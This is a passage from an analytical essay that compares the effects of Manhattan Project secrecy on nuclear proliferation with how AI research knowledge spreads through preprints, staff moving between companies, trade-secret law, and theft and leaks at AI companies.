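The controls worked best against politicians and the general public. In Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves says that as far as he knew, Harry Truman learned nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945. The controls worked much less well against American physicists. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told senators in December 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what the laboratory was doing. They had noticed that many of their most talented colleagues had moved to a remote place,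 and they kept quiet out of loyalty. Even the government's *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 stated that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on "uranium isotopes as a source of energy".

### Why Groves wanted them

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient because they concentrated on their own work. He had made this second argument more bluntly in 1954, at the hearing over Oppenheimer's security clearance. He said that if he had told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would have found so much of interest that they "would never do their own job". Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical parts of the project.

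His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later suggested another motive. In 1950 he told the secretary of the Air Force that a project like Manhattan needed a degree of secrecy possible only in wartime to prevent interference with its command. People who call the Manhattan Project's secrecy a success may therefore mean that it kept information from Germany, kept scientists on task, or kept Congress away, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

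### What workers' ignorance cost

Scientists objected to compartmentalization because nobody can tell in advance which facts a researcher will need. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos, where scientists from different parts of the laboratory discussed its problems together, and Groves tolerated the exception. The colloquia suited the laboratory because its central task, compressing plutonium with explosives, required nuclear physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts to understand one another. The barriers between laboratories remained, and Los Alamos needed elaborate agreements before it could exchange information with its sister laboratory in Chicago.

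Szilard made the most serious accusation against compartmentalization, telling the Senate in December 1945 that it had stopped American scientists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The British, who did share information, reached that conclusion and passed it on in mid-1941. Szilard said that without this failure, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

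His own dates do not quite support his claim, because the delay he described lasted about nine months, and a first test nine months before Trinity would have come in October 1944, after the Normandy landings. Individuals also caused some of the delay. Quist mentions that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, did not circulate an early draft of the MAUD report, and that Breit was secretive about research on fast neutrons. Quist thinks their secrecy probably delayed the American effort significantly.

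The evidence is clearer for thermal diffusion, which enriches uranium in a liquid between hot and cold surfaces. The Navy had been developing the method independently, and Groves knew by December 1942 that a pilot plant was running, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt it until 1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the rules to get information about the method to Oppenheimer, whose staff then officially requested what they already knew. An Army representative at Oak Ridge told visiting senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Ross Gunn, the physicist in charge of the Navy's work, had meanwhile asked the Manhattan Project for information and apparently never received any.

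Ignorance may also have endangered people at Oak Ridge. A solution of enriched uranium in water can start a chain reaction with much less uranium than dry metal would need, because water slows the neutrons. The chemist Harold Urey testified that workers at the separation plant learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before they began producing the solutions. But a member of the plant's staff told Quist in 1988 that the staff already knew about the risk and had designed their equipment to allow for it. The visitor recommended a larger safety margin, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. The plant was probably in less danger than the popular story suggests, although its staff relied on a safety calculation that they could not check with the experts at Los Alamos.

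Irvin Stewart, the research committee's secretary, later accepted part of the scientists' complaint. He thought his organisation had probably carried compartmentalization too far, because even programmes that should run separately may overlap, and exchanging information where they do saves time. He also thought the policy had made the armed services more willing to trust the scientists early on.

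### The spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was already giving information to the Soviet Union when he joined the British scientists working on the Manhattan Project. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos and joined the theoretical division, where he worked on implosion.

Fuchs told the Soviet Union about plutonium's high rate of spontaneous fission, the problem that had forced Los Alamos to turn to implosion. Soviet scientists could not measure the rate themselves because they had no plutonium. In June 1945, before the Trinity test, Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American design, though probably not in every detail.

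Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos at eighteen, independently passed on information about implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, provided rough sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges. George Koval monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and later at an Ohio plant that made polonium for the bomb's trigger, and his work took him into many parts of both sites. In October 1944 Boris Merkulov told Beria that Soviet state security was taking steps to get more detailed information about foreign work on uranium (*Letter from Boris Merkulov*).

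Some of what these people passed on remained sensitive for decades. A Russian history journal printed a set of the Soviet intelligence files in 1992. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, officials recalled and confiscated the copies, and later books on Soviet espionage left out parts of the documents.

Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could reveal. He saw components and heard gossip, but could not explain how the bomb worked. Compartmentalization did little to limit Fuchs, because his job was to help work out how implosion behaved, and he would have had that information even under a strict need-to-know rule. Oppenheimer's colloquia may have let Fuchs learn more about his colleagues' work, but abolishing them would not have kept him from learning about implosion. Compartmentalization reduced the number of people who could betray the bomb's design, but some people had to know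 it, and the project's security depended on choosing them well.

The Manhattan Project had chosen some of its people badly, and its own security staff did not find out about Fuchs. Williams recounts in *The Fuchs Case* that American code-breakers discovered his spying in 1949, when they decoded wartime messages from the Soviet embassy in New York to Moscow. Investigators wanted a confession so they would not have to reveal that they had broken the code. Hall also appeared in the decoded messages, but the government never prosecuted him.

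The Soviet project was also compartmentalized. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Some thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. His team also had to check Fuchs's description independently, in case it was wrong or a deception. Historians therefore disagree about how much time the spies saved.

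### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a technical history of the project. Groves had commissioned it in 1944 from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Groves expected reporters to question thousands of former workers once the bomb became public, and an official account would tell those workers what they could discuss. In the foreword, he wrote that the report contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and he warned that anyone who disclosed more could be punished under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that the report therefore helped keep secrets as well as publicize the project.

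Smyth worked under written rules. He could include a fact only if it helped readers understand the project as a whole or was of real use to American scientists, and only if it was unlikely to help a rival much. A fact met this second condition if competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from what they knew and the news that the bomb had worked. It also met the condition if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

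The last test meant, in effect, that the government would not try to protect what a small team could soon rediscover independently. The report therefore contains a lot of nuclear physics but little about chemistry and metallurgy, and it omits implosion. It does say that the project had used graphite to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the government had published what Pegram had asked Fermi to hide. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, even describes how the physicists had withheld their papers.

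Critics thought the Smyth Report had helped rivals by revealing which methods worked. Its defenders replied that a capable rival could have worked out nearly all of it, and that more damaging details would have leaked without an official account. The critics had a point, which Smyth's rules partly missed because they judged one fact at a time, whereas a government planning a bomb programme also wanted to know which of several expensive methods to pay for. According to the review of Holloway's book, both secret intelligence and public sources such as the Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists make those choices.

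By August 1945, however, Kurchatov already had much more detailed information from Fuchs. The report may have been more useful to the Soviet scientists and engineers who were not allowed to see the stolen documents, since anyone in the project could read a published book.

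## How much did nuclear secrecy slow other countries?

The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested atomic bombs within twenty years of the first American test, so secrecy did not stop them, but it may have delayed them. The gaps between the tests are the obvious place to look for a delay. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes his article with Spinardi on tacit knowledge, gives the approximate year each country began its programme.

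| Country | First atomic test | Years after first US test | Programme began | Years from start to test | First thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | 1942 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 | 1945 | 4 | 1953 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 | 1947 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | February 1960 | 14½ | 1955 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 | about 1955 | 9 | 1967 |

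The Soviet Union had run a small research project since 1942, but made the bomb a top priority only in 1945.

### Decisions, money and uranium

France had no weapons programme for most of its gap, and China had none for about half of its own. French politicians disagreed about whether to build a bomb, and many people in France thought only a superpower could build one. Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb two years later.

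Once a government had decided to build a bomb, it needed an industry to make one. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and chemical plants in a country devastated by war. It also had to find uranium, and by 1950 American officials believed it was rapidly exhausting its deposits in Czechoslovakia and Germany. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. Secrecy accounts for some of this delay, because the United States guarded its production methods as well as its bomb designs. But a country that knew those methods would still have had to pay for the plants and wait for them to produce.

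Britain is the best test of how much knowledge mattered, because it started with more of it than any other country. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American plutonium bomb without repeating the work. But they had left the detailed experimental results behind and had to redo many of the experiments, so American secrecy clearly delayed them. The British also struggled to manufacture parts whose purpose they understood, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. They took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had no Los Alamos veterans.

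No secrecy rule could have protected the most useful fact, that a bomb would work. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification. The explosion gave Stalin good reason to pay for a huge programme, and later tests had a similar effect elsewhere. China's tests showed poorer countries that they could build a bomb without an advanced industrial economy.

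### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much time Fuchs and the other spies saved the Soviet Union range from a few months to about two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved about two years. Holloway thinks they saved months or even years, according to a summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

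Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, thought Fuchs's material had not substantially reduced the experimental work, since his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He was defending his team's achievement, while Dean had to explain why the American monopoly had ended so early. The two accounts are also compatible, because scientists can save time by using a stolen description to rule out approaches, even if they must check everything they keep. MacKenzie notes that the Soviet Union pursued fewer approaches in parallel than the Manhattan Project had.

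If nobody had leaked anything, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949, according to the same estimates. The delay would have been shorter if the Soviet designers were waiting for plutonium anyway.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began testing how far a country could get toward a bomb without access to secret information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country" American analysts had been worrying about, meaning whichever nation got the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the project's declassified records, although the Department of Energy removed most of the technical content.

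Livermore first assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed weapons. They were asked to produce a credible design for a bomb that would give a small country real influence abroad. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They had promised to avoid classified information, and they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

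The physicists needed security clearances all the same, because any weapon they designed would be born secret.

The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the project ended in the spring of 1967 with a "hypothetical test". They did not learn the result until after they had briefed Livermore's staff, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The design apparently included enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the parts.

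This is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb offered little protection by the mid-1960s. It is weaker evidence about 1945 because, as the physicists pointed out, they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: they knew a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem, but two reviewers remarked that a real Nth country might prefer quick results.

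Most importantly, nobody built the device, so nobody had to obtain fissile material, machine it safely or find out whether the parts fit. An appendix to the report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff, and listed plutonium as the main expense. The three physicists' salaries would have been a tiny fraction of that. The physicists also said they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

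The Department of Energy still treats much of the result as secret. Its reviewers even withheld the list of publications the physicists had read, all of which were public. As in the *Progressive* case, officials evidently regarded a selection of public sources as secret in itself.

### Skills that documents do not carry

Frank told the officials he briefed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the bomb could be uninvented depends on that difference. If building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, each new country must recreate that knowledge.

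MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how badly the founders of Los Alamos underestimated their task. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be easy. Within three years, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that physics textbooks did not cover. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that even the best computer programs only approximated an explosion, and that designers still needed judgement formed by years of testing.

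Their most persuasive evidence is the history of countries copying bomb designs. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the same American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the Soviet design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. US officials have alleged that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq spent heavily on foreign equipment from the 1970s and collected the open literature thoroughly, but it had no working design when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. Inspectors partly blamed a shortage of skilled people.

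MacKenzie and Spinardi admit a weakness in the argument. Every foreign programme was making its own fissile material while it designed its bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken, and they decline to estimate it. Many weapons designers also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of judgement and experience.

The record of first tests also suggests that hands-on experience is not indispensable. Livermore's first two devices failed, but the first tests in the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have succeeded, as did India's in 1974. These countries most likely succeeded because they chose cautious designs, while Livermore was experimenting. A country that wants only a crude bomb may need less judgement than the designers of a compact American warhead. It can also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and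 from other work with explosives. In a newspaper essay, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent had done.

Tacit knowledge probably did slow most programmes, but it is a different barrier from secrecy. The United States could keep a machinist's skill from China without classifying it, by keeping the machinist at home. The Soviet Union similarly withheld expertise from China in the late 1950s, even while sending advisers there. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks" who read but would not speak, and the Soviet Union never delivered the prototype bomb it had promised.

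### Did the Soviet Union reinvent the hydrogen bomb?

Scientists working separately often reach the same result at almost the same time. In March and April 1939, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union each estimated how many neutrons a fission releases and concluded that a chain reaction was possible. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* uses this case to argue that secrecy in basic science usually delays a rival by only a few months.

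The Soviet hydrogen bomb may be an example from weapons design, although people still dispute this. Fuchs attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), so he could have told the Soviet Union what the Americans were thinking. He confessed to spying less than four years later, and his confession influenced President Truman's decisions about the American programme.

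Fuchs could not have passed on the design that eventually worked, because he was already in prison when Stanislaw Ulam and Teller proposed it in early 1951. It replaced the approach that Los Alamos had been studying in 1946. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, used a different design from the American one. The Soviet Union tested a weapon based on the same general idea as the American one in November 1955, three years after the first American test. The dates suggest that Soviet scientists took the decisive step independently, though leaked American ideas or news of the American tests may have given them a useful hint.

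Most other countries also moved quickly from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The United States took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years.

In the 1979 *Progressive* case, Judge Warren was impressed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb after twenty-six years. But only six countries had openly tested any nuclear device by then, and five of those six had gone on to build hydrogen bombs. Most countries lacked a hydrogen bomb because they lacked an atomic bomb, so the small number is poor evidence that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was working.

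### Centrifuges

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making fissile material as the most difficult step in building a bomb. In the 1940s it was also impossible to hide. Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s the gas centrifuge had changed this. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimates that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

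US officials recognised early that gas centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*, experts at the Atomic Energy Commission judged in 1960 that West Germany had the world's most extensive centrifuge programme, which was unclassified. Secretary of State Christian Herter and the Commission's chairman, John McCone, pressed European allies to put their latest research under secrecy and export controls. The Commission's staff thought classification could limit the spread of only the newest advances, so they also recommended controls on uranium and on centrifuge exports.

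Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that such controls no longer decide who gets the bomb. Drawing on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret British and American studies, he concludes that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. Because many more countries could build a bomb than have, Kemp wants governments to focus on why a state would want one.

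The states that have worried Washington most, however, had outside help building their centrifuges. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* maintains that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Pakistan's technology came from the Netherlands, where the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had worked for a centrifuge contractor, and it later spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

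Kemp could reply that a government may buy a machine it could eventually have built, because buying is quicker. That is true, but it implies that denying access to foreign technology slows a programme down. Many of the successful programmes in his history were peaceful, and some belonged to rich industrial countries, so they are an uncertain guide to how a poorer state would fare while hiding its work. Peter Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or reduce the desire for weapons, and he does not expect Kemp's article to end the argument.

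### What contained the bomb?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The actual number stayed well below that. By the end of the 1970s, six countries had tested nuclear explosives, and Israel and South Africa probably had weapons or the means to make them.

Scarce fissile material is the strongest explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons in the early decades. Producing it took most of the Manhattan Project's money, made up most of the estimated cost of an Nth country's bomb, and remained a problem for countries that had good designs. The plants were also large enough for other governments to find them and react. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, possibly depriving Iraq of its intended source of plutonium. American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail. The centrifuge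 weakened this barrier, but no rush of new nuclear states followed, which supports Kemp's emphasis on motives.

Treaties may explain part of that restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. But the treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because governments that don't want a bomb are the most willing to sign. Alliances add to the difficulty, since a country under American protection has less need for its own weapons.

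Secrecy seems to have contributed less, and its effect varied with what was secret. The evidence suggests that keeping the design of a fission bomb secret delayed a country with good physicists by a few years at most. The estimates of how much time the spies saved and the three person-years of work at Livermore both fit that range. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force was even less hopeful about classified information in general, writing in *Memorandum for the Secretary of Defense* that it was unlikely to stay secret for five years and might well stay secret for only one.

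Secrecy about how to produce fissile material probably mattered more, because it made an already difficult step harder. The best evidence comes from a failure of secrecy in the Netherlands, where centrifuge technology leaked and at least four countries benefited. Tighter security there might have delayed all of them, though nobody can say by how long.

Some of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists expected secrecy to be useful for only a short time. In November 1945 General Groves asked a committee that included Oppenheimer and Lawrence to recommend what to declassify. Its members saw good reasons to control much scientific information closely if war was likely within five or ten years, but they thought such control would weaken the United States "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

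## How does AI knowledge spread?

The physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 went against the habits of their field. AI researchers had even stronger habits of openness, and for years competing companies gave away their best methods. The leading companies now keep most of those methods to themselves. Their knowledge still gets out when staff change jobs, when someone steals or leaks it, and when rivals see from a new product that something works.

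### Publishing at once

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, which authors post before other scientists have reviewed them. The main site is arXiv, a free server founded in 1991. A preprint's public date helps settle who had an idea first. AI researchers had nothing like Szilard's plan to date papers but delay printing them, so anyone who waited to post risked losing the credit to another group.

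Companies allowed publication partly because they were hiring professors and new PhDs, many of whom would not have taken a job that stopped them from publishing. Researchers also released their code, which let others check a result and build on it.

The transformer shows how quickly this system worked. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted their paper in June 2017, and Google released code for the design the same month. A year later OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the design in the first of its GPT models, which led to ChatGPT. Google had published the central part of a future competitor's product. All eight researchers later left Google, although Noam Shazeer returned in 2024.

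The number of preprints is still growing. arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects, including physics and mathematics, in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

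Submissions to arXiv are rising partly because AI tools make research and writing faster. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, including any that are rejected. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

These numbers are a poor measure of how much frontier knowledge is being published. arXiv has complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, in which one study is split into several submissions. The volume of papers may even help a company that wants to hide something. Flerov noticed in 1942 that publication had stopped in a small field, but one missing paper among 40,000 a month would be very hard to notice.

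### The leading companies publish less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its internal dimensions, the mix of training data and the amount of compute. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out all of these and the training method, citing competition and safety. Such reports have become common. They contain many test scores and safety results but little that would help someone build the model.

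Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former staff scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder to release papers. Researchers now needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the Financial Times report and quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of a Norwegian AI company, who called the change the end of an era of openness. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

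A six-month embargo is short by nuclear standards. It makes commercial sense if a technique loses much of its value within about half a year, because rivals have found it or moved on to something better. But the embargo covers only papers that the company eventually releases, and it may never release the most valuable ones.

Companies also try to control what outsiders publish about them. Anthropic and OpenAI both let independent evaluators test their systems. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both companies wanted significant control over what the evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets.

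Stanford researchers score each AI developer out of 100 for what it discloses about its models, including how it built them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the companies disclosed least about training data and training compute, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM had the highest score, 95, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

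The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change. The 2025 edition used new criteria, as Stanford HAI acknowledges in *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, so a company could lose points without hiding more than before. It also scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Elon Musk's xAI. And the index covers many things that don't affect a rival's progress, so a company could score badly and still publish excellent papers on how to train a model.

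DeepSeek, for example, explained in its December 2024 report on V3 how it trained the model with eight-bit arithmetic, which saves memory and time, and how it worked around the slow connections between the chips that US export rules allowed it to buy. Two months later it released much of the software it used to run its chips efficiently. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it disclosed that training after the main run had used more than a tenth as much compute as the main run itself, a kind of figure that American companies rarely publish.

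Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described in 2025 how it had changed a standard training algorithm to keep a very large run from becoming unstable, but neither company published its training data. Chinese developers have had good reasons to publish their methods because they have been trying to win users and recruits from better-known American rivals. They might publish less if they took the lead.

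### People who change jobs

Unpublished knowledge leaves a company most easily when its staff leave. A researcher who moves to a rival brings tacit skills and knows which experiments failed. For example, a group of OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, including Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper.

California law makes such moves easy. Employers in many places use non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for months or years. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements with employees since 1872, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an engineer can leave one and immediately start at the other. In Britain, by contrast, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff to non-compete terms of up to a year while continuing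 to pay them. By the time they start a new job, much of what they know may be out of date.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of new staff at Anthropic stayed at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind. These ratios partly reflect size, because a large company has more people to lose and a small, fast-growing one has more jobs to fill.

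Meta hired several well-known researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in the summer of 2025. Newspapers reported pay packages of tens of millions of dollars or more for some of them. A year later, Google DeepMind was losing prominent people, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

People disagree about how much the movement of staff between companies undoes the companies' secrecy. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) asked staff at the top laboratories whether secrecy slowed the field. They tended to say it didn't, because people changed companies so quickly that the research might as well be published. Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told him that commercial pressure had reduced sharing, which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti describes this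 loss of shared ideas as one of the things slowing AI down.

Both views can be right, because a paper reaches everyone, whereas a researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge to only one new employer, often in the same city. Job changes may keep the San Francisco companies roughly level with each other while helping a university or a laboratory in Hangzhou much less. Researchers also move between countries. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

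Staff can pass on knowledge without changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an outsider might obtain an algorithmic insight, and asked experts how feasible they were. The experts rated recruiting or deceiving employees as highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also considered casual conversations and conference talks major risks that technical controls alone could not address.

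### What leavers may take with them

Trade-secret law puts some limits on how AI knowledge spreads. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. An employee who copies such files to a private account, or uses them for a new employer, can be sued, but is free to use general skills gained on the job.

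The statute also treats independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, as lawful. This is almost the opposite of the born-secret rule, because an AI researcher who independently finds OpenAI's best training method may use, sell or publish it.

Courts are also reluctant to stop someone from taking a job. Under the federal act, a judge who puts conditions on a person's new employment needs evidence of threatened misuse and cannot rely "merely on the information the person knows". California's courts have gone further and rejected the argument that some employees know so much that they will inevitably use what they know.

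xAI tested these limits in 2025. In August it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had recruited its staff in order to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI built its data centres so quickly. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, though she allowed xAI to file a new version. In her view xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but had not plausibly alleged any by OpenAI.

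That same September, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. The claims in all of these cases depended heavily on files, because copying leaves a record on a computer. A researcher who remembers a method and describes it to new colleagues leaves much less evidence for a court to examine.

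China has tried to limit contact more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage over China. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some employees. Such rules can stop a researcher from accepting a job in California or talking too freely at a conference there, but they don't restrict the papers that the same companies post online.

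### Theft and leaks

The clearest proven case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He evaded the company's monitoring by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another of his own. Google did not find out until December 2023.

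In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not contain a model's weights or a recipe for training one.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, reporting that the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board about it, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

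That weak point remains, because researchers have to discuss their methods somewhere. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers testing security had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' products. He added that OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March the company misconfigured its website software and revealed information about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Later that month it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. On the day Anthropic announced this limited release, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model.

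None of these incidents is known to have exposed the weights of Mythos Preview. The unauthorised group could use the model while its access lasted and could keep the answers it received. The source code showed competitors how Anthropic connects a model to a programmer's files and tools, which is useful to know but separate from how the company trains the model.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that security at leading AI companies is roughly good enough to stop criminal gangs but not the best-resourced states. If that is right, the public record is a poor guide to how much has been stolen, because it consists largely of clumsy thieves, accidents and intruders who were noticed. A theft by a capable state could go undetected for years, as Fuchs's spying did.

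### What a launch gives away

When a company releases a model with a new ability, its rivals learn that the ability is possible, just as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. The company usually also explains the ability to its customers.

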